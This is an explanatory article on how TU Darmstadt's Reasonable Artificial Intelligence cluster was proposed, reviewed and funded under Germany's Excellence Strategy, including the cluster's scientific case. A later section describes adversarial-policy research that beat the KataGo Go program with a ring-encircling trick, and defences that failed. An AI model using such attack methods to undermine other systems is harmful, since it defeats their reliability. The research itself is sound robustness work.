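# How TU Darmstadt's Reasonable Artificial Intelligence Cluster of Excellence Was Proposed, Selected and Funded

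## The competition and how Darmstadt prepared for it

Reasonable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) is a research cluster at the Technical University of Darmstadt, in the German state of Hesse. Its researchers want to build AI systems that need less data and computing power than today's, can reason, and keep learning once they are in use. Darmstadt professors Kristian Kersting, Mira Mezini and Marcus Rohrbach lead the cluster. Its web page, *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 participating researchers, 16 of them in Darmstadt and one each at the universities of Frankfurt, Würzburg, Tübingen, Bremen and Saarland.

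The cluster's money comes from the Excellence Strategy, a competition through which Germany's federal and state governments fund top-level university research. RAI was one of 70 winners in May 2025, and its seven years of funding began on 1 January 2026. By then TU Darmstadt had gone eleven years without a cluster of its own and had spent much of that time preparing for this round.

### How the Excellence Strategy works

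The heads of the federal and state governments agreed on the Excellence Strategy in June 2016 to succeed the Excellence Initiative, an earlier series of competitions. The rules are in the *Verwaltungsvereinbarung zwischen Bund und Ländern gemäß Artikel 91b Absatz 1 des Grundgesetzes* (2016) of the Gemeinsame Wissenschaftskonferenz, the body in which federal and state ministers settle joint research funding. The conference amended the agreement in November 2022, shortly before the round that RAI entered. The governments say they want to make German research more competitive internationally and have universities develop more distinct profiles. The federal government pays three quarters of the cost, and the university's home state pays the rest.

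There are two funding lines. The German Research Foundation (DFG) runs the competition for Clusters of Excellence, which are large projects in a particular field of research. Each is worth 3 to 10 million euros a year and is based at one university or at several that apply together. The Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises the governments on science policy, runs the competition for Universities of Excellence, which receive money as institutions. A university needs at least two clusters before it can apply on its own to be a University of Excellence.

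Two bodies decide on clusters. The Committee of Experts has 39 researchers from across the disciplines. The DFG and the Wissenschaftsrat propose them, and the ministers' conference appoints them. The Excellence Commission consists of these experts and the federal and state science ministers, and it makes the final funding decision by a simple majority of votes cast. Each expert has one vote, each of the 16 state ministers, including Hesse's, has one, and the federal minister has 16. The experts therefore have 39 votes and the ministers 32, so the experts can decide on a cluster without the ministers' support if they vote together.

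*Förderlinie Exzellenzcluster* (2022), the DFG's guidelines for this round, sets out two stages for a new cluster. A university first submits a draft proposal, which a panel of reviewers assesses after talking briefly with the researchers and the university's leadership. The Committee of Experts then compares the panels' findings and picks the drafts that may become full proposals. Universities cannot add another university as co-applicant at that point. The state's science ministry has to endorse the full proposal before the DFG will accept it. After a second panel review, the committee makes its recommendation and the Excellence Commission decides.

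Reviewers at both stages assess the excellence of the research, the researchers' records, the quality of the supporting structures and the cluster's surroundings. Under the federal-state agreement, the starting point for any award is earlier work that is outstanding by international standards. A university therefore improves its chances by hiring in a field and running joint projects in it well before applying.

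Clusters that already have funding skip the draft stage and then compete with the newcomers in the final comparison. In a 2021 statement on the German science news service idw, the Committee of Experts expected 80 to 85 per cent of existing clusters to win renewal, which would have left room for only about ten new ones on the old budget. The federal and state governments agreed in April 2022 to enlarge the programme so that new proposals would have a reasonable chance, according to a paper for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Landtag NRW (2022). The November amendment raised the yearly budget for clusters from 385 million to 539 million euros and allowed up to 70 clusters, compared with the 57 funded before.

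In the end 25 of the 70 winners were new, according to the DFG's *Decisions in the Second Round of Competition under the Excellence Strategy* (2025). Nobody outside the deciding bodies knows whether RAI would have been among the best ten.

### Darmstadt's earlier bids

TU Darmstadt has been fairly open in its announcements about how often it had lost. In June 2012, in the second phase of the Excellence Initiative, it won two graduate schools (one in computational engineering, one in energy science) but lost both of its cluster bids, according to its press office's *Exzellenzinitiative* (2012). One bid, TAIFUN, was for a new project on ceramics. The other was to renew Smart Interfaces, a cluster on what happens where fluids meet solid walls, which the university had held since 2007. Hans Jürgen Prömel, then president, regretted that the university had not repeated its earlier success with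 clusters.

TU Darmstadt reported that the DFG gave Smart Interfaces two years of phase-out funding from November 2012, and the DFG's database entry, *EXC 259*, lists 2014 as the final year. After that, the university led no cluster until 2026, though it continued to participate in a Frankfurt-led cluster on the formation of normative orders.

The next chance came with the first round of the Excellence Strategy, for which TU Darmstadt submitted five draft proposals. In September 2017 the Committee of Experts invited two of them to the second stage. This success rate was about average, as the committee invited 88 of 195 drafts nationally. The three rejected drafts came from computer science, engineering and physics (TU Darmstadt, 2017). One of the two successful drafts dealt with the physics of energy conversion. The other, "Data Analysis for the Humanities", was largely an AI project. Its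 team wanted to develop language processing, visual computing and machine learning for scholars who have little data, in deliberate contrast to commercial methods that depend on a great deal of it. RAI's founders later made a similar criticism of AI that needs large amounts of data, though they trace their cluster to a different project.

Neither full proposal won funding in 2018. TU Darmstadt's annual report, *Fortschrittsbericht 2018* (2018), covers the defeat in a few lines and says that the executive board had already given the Hessian government specific suggestions for extending LOEWE, the state's research funding programme. The board wanted LOEWE to have more money and a wider scope, to prepare Hessian universities for the next round, whose funding would start in 2026. Mezini, one of RAI's three leaders, sat on the board as vice president for research and innovation, so she was working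 on the university's strategy for the competition some seven years before she won in it.

### Building up the field

Hesse then did roughly what the university had asked. In 2020 and 2021 it ran a strategy process to help its universities choose research priorities, and it reworked LOEWE with the competition in mind. Darmstadt's request may not have been the reason, since Hesse as a whole had won only one cluster in the previous round and its other universities also wanted more.

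The first and largest investment in AI was the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence, now called hessian.AI, which thirteen Hessian universities founded in August 2020. Its main site is in Darmstadt, and Mezini and Kersting became its spokespersons. The state promised 38 million euros over five years and 20 additional professorships, according to TU Darmstadt's *Founding of the Hesse Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The founders wanted the centre to do basic research, offer teaching modules, work with companies and encourage start-ups, so the 38 million euros should not be counted as the cost of a cluster bid. However, RAI's leaders say that hessian.AI will provide the computing for the cluster's research.

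"The Third Wave of AI", or 3AI, had preparing for the competition as its stated purpose. TU Darmstadt announced the project on 1 February 2021. Hesse funded it with 5.2 million euros until 2025, through a funding line for "cluster projects" that the state had set up to prepare for the next round of the Excellence Strategy. TU Darmstadt led the work, with Goethe University Frankfurt, Frankfurt's university hospital and Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz as partners. The researchers wanted AI systems to acquire human-like abilities to communicate and think, and to recognise new situations and adapt to them without help.

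The name refers to a common way of dividing the history of AI into three waves. In the first, programmers wrote the rules. In the second, systems learned from data that people had prepared. In the third, they are supposed to reason about what they have learned and put it in context. The 3AI team planned to build such systems by combining machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation in a single programming framework, and to test them on medical problems such as cancer diagnosis.

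RAI's leaders say that 3AI laid the foundations for their cluster. Mezini, Kersting, Jan Peters and Stefan Roth, who coordinated 3AI, are all RAI researchers. The partners changed more. Nobody from Mainz or the university hospital is on RAI's list of participating researchers, and none of the cluster's four research areas is medical.

The build-up also included individual professorships. LOEWE "top professorships" give established researchers between 1.5 and 3 million euros over five years, and "start professorships" give younger ones up to 2 million over six years. A Humboldt professorship, which the federal research ministry finances, is worth up to 5 million euros and brings in a leading researcher from abroad. By the end of the centre's first funding period, hessian.AI's researchers had won four top professorships, one start professorship and two Humboldt professorships, according to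 *12 Million Euros for AI Center hessian.AI*. RAI's leaders also count five LOEWE and two Humboldt professorships that contribute to their work. The two counts presumably cover the same people, so adding them together would count the money twice.

### Hesse's help during the bid

After the Committee of Experts invited RAI to submit a full proposal, the state's support became more targeted. In 2024 Hesse spent 1.4 million euros to help its five new proposals address weak points raised in the first review, according to the Hessian Ministry of Science and Research, Arts and Culture's *Fingers crossed for the seven Hessian Clusters of Excellence proposals* (2025). An even split would have given each about 280,000 euros. The ministry also sent its state secretary, Christoph Degen, to every Hessian review session in Bonn to show the reviewers that the state supported the projects.

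The larger offer was a LOEWE top professorship, worth up to 3 million euros, for each new project that had reached the second stage. RAI's went to Carsten Binnig, a specialist in data management, with about 2 million euros over five years. TU Darmstadt announced the award on 4 July 2024 in *LOEWE Top Professorship Awarded to Prof. Binnig* (2024). Binnig had taught in Darmstadt since 2017 and had helped to found hessian.AI. In the university's longer release, *LOEWE Top Professorship for Data Management expert Carsten Binnig*, the state's science minister, Timon Gremmels, was pleased that Darmstadt had kept him. The bid therefore gained the assurance that one of its leading researchers would stay. Another RAI researcher, Heinz Koeppl, received a top professorship in June 2025, but the Excellence Commission had already decided, and TU Darmstadt did not connect the award with the cluster.

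The state funding for RAI's preparation that was explicitly tied to the competition consisted of 5.2 million euros for 3AI, 2 million for Binnig and a share of the 1.4 million. This is much less than one might assume from the figures for hessian.AI, and it excludes any money the university itself spent.

Hessian politicians have had no doubt that the spending worked. On the day of the decision, the Hessian Ministry of Science and Research, Arts and Culture listed its contributions in *Millions of euros of funding for six Hessian Clusters of Excellence* and announced that they were "paying off now". In June 2025 the governing parties, the CDU and SPD, praised the state government's support in their parliamentary motion *Exzellenzstrategie*. The Greens, who had held the science ministry until early 2024, replied a week later with their own motion, *Exzellente Forschung braucht eine langfristige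 Strategie und verlässliche Finanzierung*, which credited groundwork from the previous parliamentary term.

Two of the researchers partly agree with them. Kersting and the cognitive scientist Constantin Rothkopf ran WhiteBox, a LOEWE project on AI whose decisions people can understand. Interviewed in October 2025 for ProLOEWE's *Professors Dr. Kristian Kersting and Constantin A. Rothkopf, Ph.D*, Kersting said that RAI and The Adaptive Mind (TAM), Darmstadt's other successful cluster bid, came about partly thanks to WhiteBox. Rothkopf thought they probably could never have pursued the risky idea of merging AI with cognitive science without regional money. Both men were in a position to know, but WhiteBox's funding was about to run out, they were speaking to a newsletter about LOEWE projects, and Rothkopf ended by urging Hesse to continue its funding.

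The money quite likely helped, given how much weight the criteria put on earlier work and supporting structures. It is harder to show that it decided the outcome, because there is no similar Hessian bid without such support to compare with RAI. The state made its offers to every new project in the second stage.

However, some projects that had the support did not succeed. Hesse chose six cluster projects in 2021, and TU Darmstadt was involved in four of them. Besides 3AI and TAM, these were a project on using iron to store renewable energy, with 5.7 million euros (slightly more than 3AI), and one in nuclear physics. Neither of the last two subjects appears among the seven Hessian full proposals. According to the Greens' motion, five of the six projects reached that stage, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's list unless the party meant a different six. CoM2Life, a biomaterials bid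 by Darmstadt and Mainz, reached the second stage with the same offer of a professorship as RAI, but the Excellence Commission rejected it.

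## From draft proposal to approval, 2022 to 2025

TU Darmstadt submitted five draft proposals in 2023, and two had become clusters by May 2025. The funders have documented the procedure in detail and commissioned a survey of the reviewers, but they have said far less about why they chose any particular project.

### The draft stage

The DFG opened the round on 15 December 2022. Its call for proposals, *Excellence Strategy of the German Federal and State Governments* (2022), asked universities for a non-binding letter of intent by 1 February 2023 and a draft proposal by 4 p.m. on 31 May. The DFG received 143 drafts from 59 universities, three fewer drafts than letters of intent, according to the DFG's *Germany's Excellence Strategy* (2023).

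About 280 reviewers in 21 panels assessed the drafts by video that autumn. Mayerböck and Kreis describe the panels' work in *Review of the Clusters of Excellence in the Excellence Strategy*. (They date the drafts to 1 February 2023, apparently confusing them with the letters.) Each panel had two or three days to assess five to ten drafts from neighbouring subjects. The reviewers exchanged first impressions, questioned each team for half an hour and then discussed the drafts among themselves. Finally, each reviewer voted anonymously on a five-point scale for each of the four funding criteria.

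The half-hour conversation was a new step that universities had asked for. It may have mattered more for RAI than for most projects. In the survey, 72 per cent of reviewers from engineering, where the DFG places computer science, found the conversations very helpful, compared with 41 per cent of those from the humanities and social sciences.

The Committee of Experts, not the panels, decided which teams could submit full proposals. Two of its members sat in on each panel, and the whole committee met from 30 January to 1 February 2024 to compare the results, then invited 41 teams. The head of the Wissenschaftsrat and the president of the DFG chair the committee but have no vote, according to the DFG's *Excellence Strategy*. Katja Becker, the DFG's president, said afterwards that some of the decisions had been close, but did not say which (DFG, *Setting the Course for the Excellence Strategy*,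 2024).

The next day TU Darmstadt announced in *Successful next step in the Excellence Strategy* (2024) that three of its five drafts had got through. It was the sole applicant for one of them, RAI. The second, The Adaptive Mind (TAM), was a joint proposal with the universities of Giessen and Marburg on how people adjust their perception and behaviour to changing conditions. The third, CoM2Life, was a joint proposal with Mainz to develop soft materials that can exchange signals with living cells.

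Tanja Brühl, the university's president, regretted that the committee had turned down the other two drafts. The announcement gives only their fields, energy transition and nuclear physics. They were probably continuations of the two state-funded projects in those fields that Hesse had selected in 2021.

### The full proposals and the review in Bonn

The three teams had a little over six months to write their full proposals. On the day of the deadline, 22 August 2024, the Rhine-Main Universities (2024), an alliance of the universities of Darmstadt, Frankfurt and Mainz, announced that all three teams had submitted theirs. All 57 existing clusters applied for renewal, bringing the total for the reviewers to assess to 98 proposals.

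This time the panels met in person, and almost all of them reviewed only three proposals. The DFG grouped proposals by subject, so the same panel could review a new project and an established cluster. After the reviewers held a preliminary discussion, each team had half an hour to present its project. Fifteen of its lead researchers could attend, along with the university's leadership. The reviewers questioned them together, then held a poster session where they could discuss details with individual researchers. Finally, the reviewers met in private for a discussion and a secret vote on the same four criteria as before.

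The Hessian Ministry of Science and Research, Arts and Culture said the whole review took half a day per project. RAI's review was scheduled for January 2025, according to TU Darmstadt's *The decisive phase for the Cluster of Excellence proposals has begun* (2024). All the Hessian projects had finished theirs by 29 January.

More than 400 reviewers sat on 32 panels. Mayerböck and Kreis count 412, while the DFG's *Statistische Übersichten zu den Förderentscheidungen zu Exzellenzclustern vom Mai 2025* (2026) gives 404, seven of whom sat on two panels. About nine in ten reviewers worked outside Germany, and roughly a third of the total worked in the United States. Those from Germany were mostly members of the DFG's standing review boards, and part of their job on the panels was to explain the German system to the others. The DFG sent out 1,134 requests, of which only 36 per cent led to a place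 on a panel, down from 41 per cent in the first round.

A panel that had seen three proposals could not judge how its best compared with the best in another panel, so the Committee of Experts compared proposals across panels from 19 to 21 May 2025. It used the panels' minutes, votes and oral reports to sort the proposals into groups and draw up a recommendation for the Excellence Commission. The Commission met on 22 May and approved 70 clusters, the most the rules allowed.

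RAI and TAM appear among the winners in the DFG's *Clusters of Excellence Funding Line* (2025), but CoM2Life does not. It was the only one of the seven Hessian proposals to fail. In its announcement that afternoon, TU Darmstadt (2025) quoted Brühl as regretting the decision on CoM2Life and hoping that the proposal's ideas would find support in other programmes.

### The odds

For a new project, the draft stage was much the harder of the two.

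| | All universities | TU Darmstadt |
|---|---|---|
| Draft proposals | 143 | 5 |
| Invited to submit a full proposal | 41 (29% of drafts) | 3 |
| New clusters funded | 25 (61% of those invited, 17% of drafts) | 2 |
| Existing clusters renewed | 45 of 57 (79%) | none to renew |

There were 25 places for newcomers because the governments had added 13 clusters to the programme and 12 existing clusters lost their funding. Renewals did better than new proposals in the final comparison, even though every new proposal had already survived a severe cut. They may have done so without any favouritism, since existing clusters had up to six years of funded results to show and reviewers consider outstanding earlier work as well as a project's prospects. Mayerböck and Kreis asked the reviewers whether the criteria suited all kinds of proposals, new and old, equally well, and 87 per cent agreed while 4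 per cent disagreed.

Darmstadt did better than average at both stages, and much better than in the previous round, when its five drafts led to two invitations and no cluster. But if each of its five drafts this time had had only the average 17 per cent chance, independently of the others, the university would still have won two or more clusters about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that its bids were stronger as a group than other universities'.

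Some features of a bid that might be expected to change its chances do not explain RAI's success:

- **Number of applicants.** Joint proposals did better than single ones. The commission approved 27 of the 32 proposals with two or three applicant universities and 43 of the 66 with one. Among the new projects alone, the figures were 9 of 13 and 16 of 28. RAI won from the less successful group, and CoM2Life lost from the more successful one.
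- **Subject.** Roughly 30 of the 143 drafts came mainly from engineering, and the committee invited eight of them, or 27 per cent. That is close to the average for all subjects. Computer science and electrical engineering together ended up with 7 per cent of the funded clusters, about the same as their share of the DFG's ordinary project funding.
- **Cost.** Applicants asked for 9.4 million euros a year on average, and so did the successful ones. The DFG found no sign that the sum requested affected the chances at either stage.

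RAI may have benefited from having few direct rivals among the new projects. Judging by the titles in the DFG's *Clusters of Excellence funding line* (2024), it was the only one of the 41 invited projects about AI itself. Saarland University's nextAID³, on using AI to develop drugs, was also invited but did not win. However, the commission also renewed an existing cluster on machine learning in Tübingen. It is not known whether the committee weighed RAI against that cluster.

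### A change of partners

RAI's partner universities changed during the competition. When the Committee of Experts invited RAI to the second stage, TU Darmstadt's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) listed Würzburg, Frankfurt and Bonn as the participating universities. By November 2024, Bonn was no longer a partner, and Tübingen, Bremen and Saarland had joined. The DFG's entry for the funded cluster, *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*, lists the same five partners.

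The rules allowed this because the ban on new co-applicants did not cover other partners, and Darmstadt remained the sole applicant throughout. The others are participating institutions, meaning that researchers there take part in the cluster.

The most likely explanation is that researchers changed jobs or the team recruited new members. Each of the five partner universities has only one researcher in RAI, so a single professor's move can remove one university from the list and add another. TU Darmstadt's announcements give no reason, and without the draft's list of researchers it is impossible to tell which changes came from moves and which from recruitment.

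In either case, the increase from three partner universities to five was a smaller change than it looks, because 16 of the 21 researchers are in Darmstadt. There is so far no evidence that the reviewers criticized the draft, so the new list should not be read as a response to criticism.

### How much approval proves

On the day of the decision, the DFG said that researchers and politicians had made it together, "solely according to scientific quality criteria". Two of the four criteria concern the supporting structures and the surroundings, so the reviewers judged Darmstadt as a place to do AI research as well as the research that RAI proposed. In October 2024 the DFG and the Wissenschaftsrat (WR) said they also take account of governance, equal opportunities and how a university deals with scientific misconduct. A strong proposal from a badly organised university could presumably fail, but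 it is not possible to tell from the approval how much each factor counted.

The DFG and WR gave this explanation in reply to a long list of questions about the programme from a critical group, the Netzwerk Nachhaltige Wissenschaft. Their *Antworten auf den Fragenkatalog des „Netzwerks Nachhaltige Wissenschaft“* (2024) describes the decisions as purely science-led. It says that the commission decides only on the basis of the experts' recommendation and that the scientists have a majority, without which the commission cannot decide anything.

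The voting rules largely support this, although the ministers could outvote the other experts if they all voted together and won over only four of the 39. There is also a precedent for political influence on the number of winners, if not on their order. After the first round, the Forschung & Lehre headline *Bund macht aus 47 Clustern 57* (2018) credited the federal government with increasing the number of clusters from 47 to 57. In 2025 the commission again funded as many clusters as it could. The DFG's announcement does not mention whether the ministers changed the experts' list, and nothing suggests that they intervened for or against RAI.

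It is harder to know whether other equally competent reviewers would have chosen the same projects. In the survey of reviewers, 81 per cent of those who answered after the draft stage considered the procedure suitable or very suitable for finding the best projects. After the full proposals, the figure was 96 per cent, and nobody gave a negative answer. About 70 per cent of the reviewers took part.

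But these people were rating a process they had just taken part in, for the organisation that had invited them. Most had also seen only the three proposals in their own panel. They could judge whether their discussion had been thorough and fair, but not whether the committee had then ranked 98 proposals from every subject correctly. The survey did not test reliability, which would require the DFG to give the same proposals to a second panel and compare the verdicts. Some disagreement would be likely near the cut-off, since Becker herself described some of the decisions on drafts as close. Nobody has published a ranking, so RAI could have been a clear winner or one of the last to get in.

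The DFG and WR told their critics that publication indices and journal impact factors do not decide the outcome, and that reviewers assess achievements mainly by their quality. For this reason, the CV forms leave room for work other than journal articles. Yet according to the survey, 40 per cent of reviewers at the draft stage, and 62 per cent in engineering, had looked up researchers' performance indicators on their own initiative. They may not have relied on these figures, but the figures probably had some influence, which would tend to benefit a team with many well-known researchers.

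The DFG and WR point to several safeguards in response to the suspicion of bias. Staff check for conflicts of interest in several steps, and reviewers must declare in writing that they have none. Applicants learn the reviewers' names in advance and can object to them. The DFG also uses a short film to teach reviewers about common distortions in judgement. It has received only a few reports of possible misconduct, and investigations found most of them groundless. These precautions against partiality are sensible, but they do much less about honest disagreement, which is the more likely reason for two good panels to reach different results.

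The critics had also complained about secrecy. The funders replied that this was a misunderstanding, because applicants do receive the reviewers' comments. TU Darmstadt should therefore know what the panels liked and disliked about RAI, but neither the university nor the DFG appears to have released the comments. The only hint of their content is Hesse's offer of money in 2024 to help its new projects deal with weak points, which implies that the reviewers had found some, though not necessarily in RAI.

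The Committee of Experts is due to report in mid-2027 on its experience with the Excellence Strategy. The next external evaluation of the strategy is planned for 2035, more than two years after RAI's first funding period ends.

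## The case TU Darmstadt made for the cluster

RAI's founders argued that companies were building AI in the wrong way and that making it bigger would not help. Their proposal is not public, and the closest public text is the summary in the DFG's database entry, *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*. They call RAI a "proposed" cluster in the summary, so they presumably wrote it before the decision, perhaps for the full proposal of August 2024.

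### The diagnosis and the remedy

The summary criticizes deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, in which developers train large networks of simple computing units on many examples. The applicants acknowledge its "groundbreaking advances" but call the resulting systems unreasonable. The systems need overly large models and vast amounts of data and computing power, which has given a few big companies a monopoly. They handle reasoning, unfamiliar situations and the finer points of context poorly, and they lack common sense. They also stop learning once they are in use, so developers have to retrain them often, which is very expensive and harms the environment.

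According to the applicants, this way of learning makes AI brittle, meaning that a system can perform very well and then fail at something easy. They want to train models as sets of modules that would build up abstract knowledge of the world, reason with it and keep improving, rather than rely on "brute-force scaling" or temporary fixes. A developer could then replace one module without retraining the rest, or combine a module that follows logical rules with one that recognises images.

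The German version of the summary, available from RWTH Aachen as *Vernünftige Künstliche Intelligenz*, explains the cluster's name. "Vernünftig", like "reasonable", can mean both sensible and moderate. The applicants use it to describe the amount of resources, the quality of the data, the system's performance (which should include common sense and abstraction) and the way the system is trained. In its February 2024 announcement, TU Darmstadt added "reasonable" standards of data protection.

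The name makes the programme look more unified than it is. A system could reason very well and still use enormous amounts of electricity, or use little and reason badly, so the applicants could be right about one fault and wrong about another.

### What the four labs were to do

Kersting's favourite example of what AI is missing is a driver in a village who passes a sign with a speed limit of 120 km/h. The driver knows that the limit in German built-up areas is 50 and concludes that somebody put the sign there by mistake or as a prank. An image-recognition system reads the sign correctly but takes 120 to be the limit. Kersting used the example in 2021 to explain the "third wave" of AI in *Hello, Human!*, an article for Porsche's engineering magazine. hessian.AI's page about the cluster, *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*, repeats it and gives the fullest public account of the four labs.

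The example belongs to the Observational AI lab. Researchers usually use machine learning for perception and logic or probability to draw conclusions about traffic rules. The lab is to develop algorithms that combine these methods and give them common-sense knowledge. Its researchers also want systems to explain their conclusions in symbols that people and other machines can follow.

Systemic AI is to provide the software. The lab hopes to let AI developers concentrate on the problem they are solving, as high-level languages did for early programmers, who had previously had to manage the details of the machine. Its approach is "neuro-symbolic" programming, in which a developer combines neural networks and explicit rules in one program. The developer should be able to train the parts separately and modify them after the system is in use. The lab also plans to redesign databases and user interfaces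 to work with such systems.

In the Active AI lab, software agents are to learn by trial and error in virtual worlds with simulated physics. They should need less and less supervision and eventually set their own learning goals. The researchers hypothesize that an agent with the right built-in assumptions can learn from less data and apply what it has learned to new surroundings.

Challenging AI is to measure whether the other three labs' work succeeds. With help from cognitive science, its researchers will collect and extend tests that AI still fails. The page's two examples are Winograd problems, which require the reader to work out what a pronoun refers to, and Kandinsky patterns, which are arrangements of simple shapes governed by a hidden rule. The first was an odd choice, because language models had largely mastered the original Winograd problems before the competition opened. Benchmarks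 can go out of date quickly, which is a practical difficulty for a lab meant to guide the other three for seven years.

### How the wording changed

TU Darmstadt made the same case publicly several times during the competition. After the February 2024 announcement, it published *Visions for AI research* (2024), about the team's retreats, and *Research for a more sensible AI* (2024), which introduces a video interview. When the cluster won, hessian.AI published *Reasonable and safe*. Justus Thies, one of RAI's researchers, reposted that text on 23 May 2025 as *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*, so the original appeared on the day of the decision or the day after.

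| Text | Date | AI's weakness in reasoning | How RAI would train models |
|---|---|---|---|
| hessian.AI's *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence* | undated | "cannot reason" | "decentralized" |
| TU Darmstadt, announcement | 2 February 2024 | "inability to reason" | "efficiently" |
| TU Darmstadt, retreats | 18 June 2024 | "lack of logical reasoning" | "modular, decentralised" |
| TU Darmstadt, interview | 1 October 2024 | "lack of logical reasoning" | not mentioned |
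| DFG's *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence* | undated, before the decision | "struggle with reasoning" | "modular" |
| German summary at RWTH Aachen | undated, before the decision | "nicht logisch denken" (cannot think logically) | modular design |
| *Reasonable and safe* | May 2025 | "inability to reason" | "efficiently" |

The dates of these texts are too uncertain to show that the applicants softened "cannot reason" to "struggle with reasoning" as AI improved. hessian.AI's page combines material from different times. Its main text calls the cluster an idea that "has been proposed" and mentions HELM, a set of language-model tests that Stanford researchers released in November 2022, but the quotations from the spokespersons come from the May 2025 announcement. The main text is probably older than the DFG summary, though it could have been written at almost any time between the draft and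 the approval.

The German summary also contains the blunt claim, and the English one the milder claim. Translation explains some of the other differences. TU Darmstadt wrote of "mangelndes logisches Denkvermögen" in its German press release of May 2025 and of "inability to reason" in the English release of the same day. The German phrase can mean either that the ability to think logically is absent or that it is insufficient. The most careful wording is in the language that most of the reviewers read, but this may be a coincidence.

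The change from "decentralized" to "modular" could matter more. Decentralised training would let several owners contribute to a model while each kept control of its own data, and hessian.AI's page connects it with privacy and ownership rules. A modular model, however, can be trained by one company in one data centre, so decentralisation was the part of the plan that dealt most directly with monopoly. Both versions of the DFG summary omit decentralisation and data protection. But the team used "decentralized" and "modular" together in June 2024, two months before the deadline, and data protection was back in the press releases of October 2024 and May 2025, so the applicants may simply have run out of space in the summary.

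The May 2025 announcement adds two political arguments. Kersting calls a "sovereign European artificial intelligence" vitally important at a time when dependence on foreign technology is adding to geopolitical tension. This resembles the earlier complaint about monopoly, but the concern is now which countries the companies belong to. Rohrbach cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose efficient language models had attracted wide attention that winter, as a sign of how fast AI can advance with fewer resources. He sees this as an opportunity for Europe.

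DeepSeek doesn't fit RAI's case well, because its engineers saved computing power by improving ordinary deep learning, without the fundamental redesign that RAI calls for. The models that made it famous came out after the deadline for full proposals, so Rohrbach's argument cannot have been in the written bid. The team may have made that argument, or the one about sovereignty, to the reviewers in Bonn in January 2025, but an announcement published after the decision is not evidence that they did.

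### Whether RAI was a safety bid

The title of the May 2025 announcement also adds the word "safe". In February 2024, TU Darmstadt had not used the word in its description of RAI, but had used it in its description of The Adaptive Mind, which was to help develop "safe AI and robot technology".

The applicants had talked about danger in general terms from the start. Rohrbach said in February 2024 that current systems "pose some risks". The applicants wrote in the DFG summary that they wanted to reduce the "potential harms" of unreasonable AI, and in the German version they called such systems dangerous "if used wrongly". Mezini promised in 2025 that reasonable AI would minimise risks, and Rohrbach spoke of trustworthiness.

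They are mostly concerned with reliability, since a system that misjudges an unusual situation can hurt somebody. AI safety researchers also worry about capable systems that resist correction or pursue goals their developers did not intend. Making systems pursue the intended goals is called alignment. None of the four labs is named for safety or alignment, and no public description sets out a research programme on either.

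Some of the planned work could still make AI safer. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique called shielding, in which a layer of explicit rules checks each action that a neural network proposes and can block it. Training with rewards and penalties only encourages good behaviour, whereas a shield can enforce it, provided the network correctly identifies what the rules refer to. In the paper's example, a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because stopping is correct in both cases, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights. The error goes unnoticed until engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. Kersting's road-sign system would face the same problem.

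The Active AI lab's plans raise more concerns. An agent that chooses its own learning goals with little supervision is harder to predict, and a system that keeps changing after its release may no longer behave as it did in testing. The lab's agents are meant to run in simulations, which limits the harm they could do, but the public texts present self-chosen goals and lifelong learning only as advantages.

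In the abstract for a public lecture in Giessen, *Vernünftige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), Kersting calls worries about control over AI and the loss of human autonomy justified. The fairest reading is that RAI was a bid to make AI more capable and efficient, and that the applicants expected greater safety to follow.

### The Go program that lost

The most striking evidence in the DFG summary is that an AI able to beat the world champion at the board game Go "can also be easily tricked into defeat". Kersting made a stronger claim in February 2024, saying that the system that beat the champion "can still easily be defeated", but he was confusing it with another program.

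Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. KataGo is a later and stronger Go program that anybody can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second AI to find weaknesses in a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs.

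People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it to beat KataGo, according to CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023). A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* says that he won 14 of 15 games and that ChatGPT shares the underlying weakness. RAI's applicants also pair Go with ChatGPT, so they may have had this report in mind.

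Nobody appears to have tried the attack on AlphaGo itself, which DeepMind never released, but it would probably have worked. Wang and colleagues mention another team that beat a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, in 65 per cent of games when the replica was playing at least close to the level of the best humans. The DFG summary's wording about an AI that *can* beat the champion is therefore accurate.

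Later work strengthened the applicants' point about temporary fixes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, by KataGo's developer, added examples of the attack to the program's training, but a new opponent beat that version in 91 per cent of games with a different trick. The second put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games. The third used a different type of neural network, but the ring attack still worked. The researchers concluded that a robust Go program would probably need significant design changes, and RAI's founders say much the same about AI in general.

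However, KataGo's losses complicate the case for RAI, because they show that combining intuition with deliberate calculation, as Kersting recommends, does not by itself make a system robust. KataGo combines a neural network's quick assessments with a methodical search through possible moves, and it still lost more often than not when it examined ten million positions per move.

### The diagnosis in 2026

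The claim that AI cannot reason is now wrong. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein ran his own checks, including one with a separately written checking program, and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports.

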